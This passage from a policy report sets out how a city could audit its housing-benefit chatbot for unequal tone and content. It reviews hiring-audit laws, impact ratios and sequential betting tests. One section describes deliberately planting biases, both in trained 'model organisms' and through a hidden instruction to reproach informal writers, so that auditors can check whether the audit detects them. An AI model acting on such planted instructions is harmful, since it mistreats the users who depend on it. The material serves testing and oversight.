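Missing data makes many of the ratios unreliable. Candidates often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits reported gaps of this kind. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a ratio could move if all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. Let s be the number selected from the group, n the number who applied, and x the number of unidentified applicants. The group's true selection rate then lies between:

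s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose that 25 people of unknown sex had also applied in the example above. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anything from 40 / 125 = 0.32, if none were selected, to 65 / 125 = 0.52, if all were. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.04. On this kind of assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The team acknowledges that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants resembled the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

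Some audits contained little information about the employer's own hiring. The law allows employers to pool their data with other users of the same tool, and to use invented test data when real data are scarce. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Few reports included the tool's version number, so readers comparing 2023 with 2024 could not tell whether the software had changed. Some employers also posted the new audit at the old web address, overwriting the earlier one.

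Part of the trouble is that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Even the impact ratio, which by definition cannot exceed 1, caused confusion. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, usually because the auditor had not used the most selected group as the baseline.

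### Why an impact ratio cannot register tone

An impact ratio compares how often people in each group get a favourable outcome. If receiving an answer counts as favourable, both tenants who wrote about late rent had a favourable outcome. In a thousand such cases, both groups would have a rate of 100% and the ratio would be 1, no matter how many of the informal writers the chatbot also reproached.

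An auditor could count "a reply without a reproach" as the favourable outcome instead. Suppose the chatbot reproaches 3% of formal writers and 15% of informal ones. Then:

ratio for replies without a reproach = 85 / 97 ≈ 0.88

ratio for reproaches = 3 / 15 = 0.2

Both ratios come from the same replies, but the first easily passes the four-fifths rule, while the second shows that informal writers are five times as likely to be reproached. Because most replies contain no reproach, the chatbot can pass or fail depending on whether auditors count replies with a reproach or replies without one.

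The version for scores has a different fault. Comparing each group with the median discards the size of the gap, which is the most important thing to measure in an audit of tone. If a judge rates the warmth of every reply to formal writers at 4.01 and every reply to informal writers at 4.00, the median is 4.005. All the formal writers and none of the informal ones are above it, so the impact ratio is zero, even though no reader could notice the difference. The ratio would still be zero if the informal writers' replies had scored 1.00.

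### Which laws reach a chatbot that only gives information

Most current rules on automated systems apply only to decisions, so most of them don't cover a city chatbot that explains housing benefit while staff decide the claims.

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include evaluating eligibility for essential benefits on behalf of public authorities, and classifying emergency calls or deciding which to answer first, the task that Guey and colleagues gave their models. Explaining the rules for benefits does not by itself make a chatbot high-risk, though the chatbot must make clear that users are dealing with an AI system. A chatbot that asked for a tenant's income and savings and then told the tenant whether they qualified would probably be high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such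 as these, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Britain's Public Sector Equality Duty is broader. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies, in everything they do, including running an information service, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the police. A council that rents a chatbot could expect a court to treat a vendor's secrecy the same way.

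The Act's ban on discrimination by service providers also covers the quality of a service and how it is provided, so a difference in courtesy could in principle fall under it. Most rules on automated decisions don't extend that far. But informal writing is not a protected characteristic, so a tenant would have to show that reproaching informal writers disadvantages people of a particular race, age or other protected group.

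Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to test automated systems for bias before launch if the systems make or support administrative decisions about people. A chatbot that only gives information makes no such decision. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. General information will seldom meet that definition, and the memorandum does not bind cities.

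Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required annual impact assessments, but the law that replaced it in May 2026 dropped them, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences important decisions, including those about public benefits. It excludes chatbots that give information, make referrals or answer questions, provided that nobody intends, configures or markets them for use in such decisions and that they have an acceptable use policy forbidding the use of their output in one. The city could lose the exclusion if benefit officers started to consult the chatbot's conversations when deciding claims.

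The Colorado law defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado" and does not specify whether that includes public agencies. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| Rule | Covers an information-only chatbot? | Who checks | When | What becomes public |
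|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No | An independent auditor | Every year | A summary on the employer's website |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No | The provider, usually by self-assessment; public deployers assess effects on rights | Before use, after a substantial modification, and by monitoring in use | A database entry with a summary of the rights assessment |
| Britain, Public Sector Equality Duty | Yes | The public body | Continuing duty, no set interval | General equality information, not necessarily test results |
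| Canada, federal directive | No | The department, with peer review for riskier systems | Before launch, on a schedule, and when function or scope changes | The impact assessment and at least a summary of any peer review |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Rarely | The agency, including a reviewer who did not build the system | Before use and by monitoring in use | A yearly list of AI uses |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No, if it meets both conditions | No bias audit | No audit; developers must tell deployers about material updates | Notices to the people affected |

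New York requires audits yearly, regardless of changes to the model, and their results can go out of date well within a year. Facchini argues that the law should instead require a new audit whenever the model changes, make providers announce such changes, and have every response identify the version that produced it. Colorado's law does part of this by requiring developers to tell deployers about any update likely to affect the system's output in a relevant way, including changes to default settings. But this requirement covers only systems used for important decisions, so a city whose chatbot only provides information would have to require the same notice in its contract with the provider.

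### Using sensitive data to test for bias

Data protection law restricts how a public body may record which groups its users belong to. European law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not to data on sex or age.

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Providers must also limit access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, so a city should check the current consolidated text before relying on the permission. British law separately lets organisations process some sensitive data,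 including data on ethnicity and health, to monitor equality of treatment.

Counterfactual pairs with invented users largely avoid the problem of missing demographic data. New York's hiring audits could not use invented users when they relied on real applicants, which is why missing data weakened them so much. An auditor who recruits people to rate replies may still need to ask about their ethnicity or first language, but can do so with their consent.

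### Whether audits should be compulsory

The argument for requiring audits by law is that a tenant can't tell from one reply whether other people get kinder ones, and the organisation that could most easily compare replies may not want to know. New York's law, despite its faults, made 116 audits public. Without them, nobody outside the companies could have found the low ratios, the gaps in the data or the random scores.

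Opponents can reply that these audits came from the employers that chose to publish. In interviews for a study related to Wright and colleagues' work, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An unfavourable result could help someone sue the employer, while the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day. If employers withhold their worst results, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination. This is a strong argument against letting audited organisations decide whether the law covers them, but a weaker argument against compulsory audits, since a law could name the services it covers. This would be fairly easy for public chatbots, because anyone can see whether a city has one.

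A more serious objection is that a weak audit can make a poor system look respectable, which critics call "audit washing". Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A city could similarly misuse an impact ratio of 1 for its chatbot by presenting equal access as proof of equal treatment.

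Gerchick and colleagues propose a central public archive, a standard format, version numbers, and a requirement to keep old audits online. These rules would make bad audits easier to spot, but would not remove the auditor's incentive to please the client who pays. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this incentive can be changed. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Unlike pollution, however, condescension in a chatbot's replies has no agreed unit of measurement.

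If a law on chatbot tone set a pass mark for one score, such as the number of apologies per reply, a deployer could meet it by adding apologies to every message, including the ones that blame the tenant. A requirement to publish the test messages after use, along with the replies and the human ratings, would be harder to satisfy with a cosmetic change. It would also let tenants' groups dispute the auditor's judgement of what counts as respectful.

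## A recurring audit for a public service, step by step

Most parts of a recurring audit of how a public chatbot treats its users already exist, and a city could assemble them for the housing chatbot, but none of the studies or laws described so far provides a complete one. The closest municipal example involves a different task. *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses language models to label what people say about homelessness online, in the news and at council meetings, and it includes written rules for auditing that monitor. The researchers developed the monitor with the city of South Bend, Indiana, and local non-profit groups, which planned to adopt it but had not yet done so.

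The table shows which steps have a published precedent and which parts are a synthesis that nobody has tested as a whole.

| Step | Published precedent | Synthesis for the housing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define harms with affected users | Karr and colleagues | Tenants judge the chatbot's replies |
| 2. Build pairs in every service language | Guey and colleagues | Real questions, each with a list of facts a good answer needs |
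| 3. Test the full live system | Few; most studies test the model alone | All messages go through the public service |
| 4. Send each message repeatedly | Haque and colleagues | Five replies per version |
| 5. Score substance, then tone | Separate methods for each | Both scores come from the same replies |
| 6. Send flagged pairs to people | Haque and colleagues | People also read some unflagged pairs |
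| 7. Sort the gaps | None | The five questions about harm |
| 8. Apply limits set in advance | Karr and colleagues, for labelling errors | Limits on unequal treatment |
| 9. Act, publish and re-test | Partial | A named person can suspend the service |

### Preparing the test

The city starts by asking tenants what they would count as bad treatment. It could pay a panel to read pairs of replies and explain what they object to. The panel would include people who write informally, people who learned English as adults, and older people. The result should be a list of specific harms, such as "blames the tenant for the office's delay" or "leaves out the right to appeal". Reviewers will agree on these more easily than on whether a reply is cold.

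In the South Bend project, staff at two non-profits, including people who had experienced unstable housing, helped define the monitor's 16 categories. Local partners asked for a separate category for racist remarks. But of the 1,698 items people labelled, a majority of labellers judged only five racist, too few to measure how well a model detects such remarks. If tenants name a harm that is equally rare, the city will have to write questions likely to provoke it, because a general sample will contain few examples of it.

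Next, the auditor takes questions from the chatbot's logs and removes personal details. The topics should appear about as often as they do in real use, with some extra ambiguous questions added. A benefits adviser lists the facts each answer should contain. Native speakers then write each question in four versions: formal standard English, informal standard English, a local dialect, and the English of someone still learning it. A smaller set of question pairs varies a stored name or a stated age.

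Every language the chatbot offers needs its own set of test messages. For the Mandarin half of their study of police calls, Guey and colleagues had a certified interpreter replace the street names and institutions with culturally appropriate ones. A city can adapt its formal messages in the same way.

The auditor sends the messages through the public website, or through an exact copy with the same instructions, filters, documents and memory settings. The auditor should send the two versions of a question close together and in random order. If all the formal messages went out in the morning and the provider changed the model at noon, the change would look like bias. The city keeps a private list of the test conversations so it can remove them from its usage figures.

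### Collecting and scoring the replies

Each version goes out several times, so that the auditor can separate the effect of the cue from ordinary variation. Haque and colleagues do this by subtraction:

corrected difference = difference between identities − difference between repeats of the same identity

If replies to different identities differ by 0.06 on some measure of wording and repeated replies to one identity differ by 0.05, subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 0.01. The formula sets any negative result to zero, but an auditor who averages many results should keep the negative ones, because otherwise chance alone will produce a positive average.

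The auditor scores substance first, marking each expected fact as present or absent and noting any false statements. Reviewers can check the facts against official guidance, and scoring them first prevents irritation at a rude reply from affecting the count. The auditor then scores the tone of every reply, including incomplete ones.

An LLM judge can do the first reading, but people should decide the cases it flags. They should also read a random sample of the rest, to estimate what the judge missed. Suppose an audit produces 3,000 pairs and the judge flags 120, of which reviewers confirm 90. They also read 200 of the other 2,880 and find two harmful pairs. The estimated number of missed cases is:

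2,880 × 2 / 200 ≈ 29

By this estimate, the judge caught about three quarters of the harmful pairs, but the figure is rough because two cases in 200 could mean anywhere from about 4 to about 100 missed pairs. A city can make this estimate only if it also reads some of the pairs the judge didn't flag.

The auditor then applies the five sorting questions to the confirmed gaps, to separate harmful differences from harmless ones.

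### Planting a known bias

If an audit finds no bias, the chatbot may be fair, or the audit may be unable to detect bias that is there. To tell these apart, the auditor can run the same procedure on a chatbot with a known bias.

Researchers already build models for this purpose, which they call model organisms. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions. One bias made the model favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another made it choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third made it choose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers checked each model with two rates:

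trigger rate = biased answers / questions that contain the cue

counterfactual rate = biased answers / matched questions without the cue

A bias has been planted successfully if the model often gives the biased answer to the target group (a high trigger rate) and rarely gives it to other groups (a low counterfactual rate). If both rates are high, the model gives the biased answer to everyone, and an audit that compares groups should find no difference.

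The researchers then gave an AI auditor ten answers from each of 163 biased models, let it question each model, and scored its description of the bias. It was best at identifying the racial bias, then the gender bias, and worst at the age bias. Without special tools for examining a model's internals, it did better when the model mentioned the patient's trait in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A housing chatbot normally shows no reasoning, and its auditor starts with no examples of the bias, though counterfactual pairs make a difference easier to see. The experiment therefore does not predict how often a city's audit would succeed, but it does show that an audit can find one kind of bias and miss another.

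The city probably can't retrain a rented model to test its audit, but it can plant a bias in two simpler ways. It can add an instruction to a private copy of the chatbot, such as "remind people who write informally that they must pay rent on time", and count how often the copy follows the instruction. This tests the whole audit. It can also insert a reproach into a known number of stored replies, which gives exact control over how many replies are biased but tests only the scoring and review.

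Someone outside the audit team should plant the bias in one copy of the chatbot, and the team should test both that copy and an unaltered one without knowing which is which. If the audit finds 45 of 50 planted reproaches, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The city should also plant milder faults, such as a missing sentence about appeals, and vary how often they occur. Wang and colleagues could weaken a bias by blending the trained model with the original. Similarly, a city can insert its reproach into 20%, 10% and then 5% of replies to find the rate at which the audit no longer detects it.

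### Limits, suspension and remedies

The city should write down its limits before it sees any results, because otherwise the people who run the chatbot may decide that whatever gap appears is acceptable. The limits below are invented, and none of the laws described earlier sets such figures for tone.

| Finding | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A group misses a payment, deadline or right of appeal more often | 1 percentage point | Switch off the topic the same day and show official guidance and a phone number |
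| A group gets more reproaches or insults | 2 percentage points | Correct within two weeks, or switch off the topic |
| Any group gets reproaches or insults | 1% of replies | Correct within two weeks, even if all groups are equal |
| A group gets less warmth | 0.2 on a five-point scale | Ask the tenants' panel whether it matters |

The third limit catches a chatbot that treats everyone equally badly. The city must also decide what to do when the evidence is uncertain. For warmth, it could act only if the whole confidence interval lies beyond the limit, and collect more replies if the interval includes the limit. For missing payments, it would be safer to act unless the whole interval lies within the limit.

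The plan should also include the rule for combining judgements, because anyone free to choose it afterwards could make the problem appear large or small. Karr and colleagues combined six models to identify posts that opposed local homelessness projects. When one model's vote was enough to count a post, the share of such posts was 21 percentage points too high. When all six had to agree, it was 2.6 points too low.

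A named official should have the power to suspend the chatbot without asking the vendor or the team that promotes it, and a deputy should have the same power at night and at weekends. Similarly, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to have a plan to stop using a high-impact AI system when it performs badly, and to stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risk.

Suspending the service also does harm, because some tenants cannot phone during office hours. Switching off one topic, or returning to an earlier version that passed the audit, will often do less harm than closing the whole service. The city should arrange for enough telephone staff in advance.

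Fixing the chatbot doesn't help tenants who already received a bad answer. According to Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*, a law firm's summary, the memorandum requires remedies or appeals for people affected by AI-enabled decisions. For the housing chatbot, the city could search its logs for replies that left out the emergency payment, contact the tenants it can identify, and accept late applications from anyone who relied on such a reply.

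The published results should give the date, the versions tested, the limits, and every result, including failures. Haque and colleagues say their audit can show that a model's replies to certain prompts varied more or less in one period, but not that a model is fair or biased in general. A city could similarly report that "informal writers missed the right to appeal 0.4 percentage points more often in this audit", with a confidence interval, but should not announce that its chatbot is free of bias.

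### What a fix can break

The easiest way to close a gap in style is to give everyone the same style, but this can widen the gap in how well people are served. Suppose 90% of fluent readers and 85% of people still learning English can find the deadline in replies written to suit them. If the city switches to one formal style, those figures might become 90% and 70%. An audit of the wording would find no difference between the groups, even though the gap in finding the deadline had grown from five percentage points to twenty. After changing the style, the city should therefore test whether people from each group can find facts in the new replies.

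Another bad fix is to remove sympathy from every reply. This closes the gap in warmth only because formal writers now get cold replies too. It would meet a limit on the gap alone, so the city also needs a minimum standard for all users.

A more elaborate remedy is to have other models check each reply before the user sees it. In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026), one model writes the reply, a second checks it against written guidelines on discrimination and stereotypes, and a third revises it if necessary. A guideline against blaming users for official delays might catch the reproach. But a checker that sees only one reply cannot detect that another tenant got a warmer reply or an extra option. The revising model could also delete a deadline while improving the tone, so the auditor has to score substance again after adding the revising model.

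After a fix, the city should re-run the full set of pairs and add some questions it has not used before, because a change that helps informal writers could make replies worse for older tenants or in another language. It can run the failed pairs first to see quickly whether the fix works.

### Schedule and triggers

The city needs a small continuous sample to catch sudden changes and a fuller periodic audit to measure smaller gaps. It could send 50 pairs a week through the chatbot and run the full set of 200 questions every three months. It should also run extra audits after events that may have changed the service.

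Karr and colleagues similarly recommend that people check the South Bend monitor at least quarterly if its labels feed a public dashboard, and whenever its model, prompt or categories change. For a category that makes up about 5% of posts, they suggest checking about 200 posts per cycle, which should include about ten from that category.

Good evidence supports the rule about prompts. One small model overcounted posts opposing local homelessness projects by about 10 percentage points with one prompt and by about 40 with another. The prompts differed only in the order of some items and in one line describing the model's role.

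The 200-item sample size transfers less well. If 5% of replies contain a reproach, 200 replies give a margin of error of about three percentage points, enough to notice a large problem. But if the chatbot gives formal writers the warmer reply in 55% of pairs, a standard test on 200 pairs has only about a 30% chance of detecting that difference.

| Trigger | How the city finds out | What to test again |
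|---|---|---|
| Model or its settings | Provider's notice, or a new model name in the replies' records | Everything, before the switch if possible |
| System prompt, filter or search | The city's own change records | Everything |
| Guidance documents | The editors who update them | Questions on the affected topics |
| Benefit policy | The benefit office | Affected topics, with new lists of expected facts |
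| User population | New languages or topics in the logs | New pairs written with the new users |

Several similar complaints should prompt a smaller test of the situation they describe. If only the LLM judge changes, the auditor can rescore stored replies instead of testing the chatbot again.

### Why repeated checks mislead

The weekly sample creates a statistical problem. An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every twenty audits of a fair chatbot. If the city runs an independent test every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

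1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

It should expect two or three false alarms a year. Staff who investigate each one and find nothing will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

A Bonferroni correction, which would divide the 5% threshold by 52, makes the test nearly useless for small gaps. With 50 pairs a week and a true preference of 55 to 45, each weekly test would have about a 0.5% chance of detecting the gap, and the city would have less than a one in four chance of detecting it in a year. Each test uses only that week's data, although a slight preference that appears week after week is good evidence of bias.

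Some monitoring tools have the same limitation. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Amazon SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures for each scheduled period and raises an alarm if the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. The paper's own monitor instead adds up small excesses across periods.

### A sequential test by betting

A sequential test lets the auditor check the results after every pair without raising the overall false-alarm rate. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) explains its test through an imaginary gambler who doubts that a system is fair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each result before seeing it. If the system is fair, the bets are fair too, and the gambler can't make money on average. If the gambler gets rich anyway, the system is probably unfair.

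For the housing chatbot, the gambler could bet that the reply to the formal writer will be the warmer one. After each pair, the wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × d)

Here d is 1 if the formal writer got the warmer reply, −1 if the informal writer did, and 0 for a tie. The stake, λ, is the share of the wealth the gambler risks, and the auditor must choose it before seeing the result. With a stake of 0.1, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9.

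The auditor reports bias when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the city accepts. For a 5% rate, the threshold is 1 / 0.05 = 20. If the chatbot has no preference, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs (Ville's inequality).

Suppose the formal writer actually gets the warmer reply in 55% of pairs. After 600 pairs without ties, the gambler would typically have won 330 bets and lost 270:

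wealth = 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ ≈ 20.2

The test therefore detects the preference after about 600 pairs, or 12 weeks at 50 pairs a week. This number varies widely by chance. About half of such audits would finish within 500 pairs, but roughly one in ten would need more than 1,200.

Larger differences show up much sooner. The gambler can also bet on reproaches, with d equal to 1 when only the informal writer gets one and −1 when only the formal writer does. If the chatbot reproaches 15% of informal writers and 3% of formal ones, a gambler using a stake of 0.5 would typically have 20 after about 75 pairs, in the second week.

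#### Choosing the stake

A fixed stake works well only if the auditor guesses the size of the gap about right. With a stake of 0.1, the wealth tends to shrink if the true preference is weaker than about 52.5 to 47.5, because a win does not quite make up for a loss. Chugg and colleagues avoid this guess by setting each stake from earlier results only, within a range of −0.5 to 0.5. A negative stake is a bet in the opposite direction, so their method can also detect a preference for informal writers.

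An auditor who prefers fixed stakes can split the starting money between two gamblers who bet in opposite directions. Each gambler then has to multiply their share by 40 instead of 20, which takes about 740 pairs in the example. If the city tests ten comparisons in one direction and wants a 5% false-alarm rate across all ten, each gambler has to multiply their starting money by 200, which takes about 1,060 pairs.

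The city may also want to ignore trivial gaps. The tolerance version of the test subtracts an allowed gap, ε, from each result:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (d − ε))

A second gambler bets in the opposite direction, and the audit raises an alarm when either gambler's wealth reaches 2/α. A preference of 55 to 45 is a gap of 0.10, so if the city tolerates a gap of 0.04, only 0.06 is left to detect. The number of pairs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of that remainder, so the test needs nearly three times as many pairs as it would if the city tolerated no gap.

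#### What the test cannot do

A wealth below 20 does not show that the chatbot is fair, so the periodic audit still needs an equivalence test.

The test can also be slow to detect a bias that begins after a long fair period. After 600 fair pairs at a fixed stake of 0.1, the typical wealth is about 0.05, so a gambler would need about 600 more pairs to get back to 1. The city should therefore start a new test whenever a known change occurs. Each new test adds a chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance below 5%, the city could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a study of monitoring credit-risk models, also uses restarts to detect changes.

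The guarantee applies to the questions the auditor samples. If ambiguous questions make up 20% of real use but 50% of the test, the test measures the wrong average unless the auditor gives them less weight. Chugg and colleagues weight each result by its question type's share of the population divided by that type's share of the sample, which here is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for ambiguous questions and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for the rest. They then have to make smaller bets, which slows the test. A biased judge would also defeat the guarantee, because the judge's errors would make the gambler rich.

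The researchers tested their method on data about credit, health insurance and the US census, not on the tone of chatbots. The method usually detected unfair models sooner than a properly corrected series of ordinary tests. An uncorrected series was occasionally faster, but had a very high rate of false alarms.

### Version logs and contracts

When a gap appears, the city needs to know what has changed since the last audit. Facchini advises organisations to use a fixed model version where the provider offers one and to record which model answered each request. Some providers also attach a code, called a fingerprint, to replies to identify the setup that produced them. The city should run a new audit when the fingerprint changes or when it receives notice that the model will be withdrawn or redirected.

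For each reply, the housing chatbot's log should record:

- the date, the model requested and the model that answered
- the versions of the system prompt, filters, search settings and guidance documents
- the randomness and memory settings

The audit team keeps a separate record of the questions, the judge model and the scoring instructions, so it can tell a change in the chatbot from a change in the test.

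The contract determines how much the city learns from its provider. The Council on Criminal Justice (2026), an American policy organisation, recommends that public agencies require notice of any system change, evidence of bias testing across demographic groups, and disclosure of known biases. It also recommends that human operators be able to override the system. The city's contract could also include a notice period long enough to run the full audit, permission for outsiders to test the service and publish the results, and a right to return to the previous version.

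Before buying a chatbot, a public service can ask the vendor how often the model changes, whether the service can stay on the current version, and how it can monitor performance. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* form asks vendors these questions. The answers don't replace testing. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form of this kind from the GovAI Coalition, a group of hundreds of US local governments, and note that there is little evidence about how vendors and governments use such documents. TechBetter's *New research*, a co-author's summary of the study, recommends treating the documents as a way to build trust, not as an assessment of quality.

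A small city may not get every term it wants. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. If the provider refuses to promise notice, the city can still keep its own log and run the weekly sample, but it should budget for more unplanned audits.

### Independence and cost

The chatbot's own team can run the weekly sample, because it can respond fastest. An outside auditor should run at least some of the periodic audits, and the city's audit committee should choose and pay that auditor. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), an auditor trusts only the questions and answers it has collected itself, not data supplied by the platform. The housing chatbot's auditor should likewise collect replies through the public website and keep the unused questions secret from both the city and the provider. It can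 still use the city's logs to investigate causes.

People's time will probably cost more than the model's replies. With 200 questions in four versions and five replies to each, a full audit produces 4,000 replies per language. Comparing the other three versions with the formal one gives the 3,000 pairs in the earlier example, where people read 320 of them. If two reviewers each spend three minutes on a pair, the reading takes 32 hours per language, or 128 hours a year for four audits. Writing the questions, consulting tenants and investigating the results would take more time.

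An auditor can reduce the number of replies needed somewhat by choosing each new question based on earlier results. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) uses this approach to make repeated audits affordable for independent auditors, and reports substantial savings over simpler sampling in two case studies. But because the questions are chosen to be informative, the share of bad replies found this way is not the share that tenants receive. A city with little money could use this method to search for problems and keep a small random sample to measure how common they are. The city could also audit fewer demographic groups each quarter, provided that it covers every group within the year and retests them all when the model changes.
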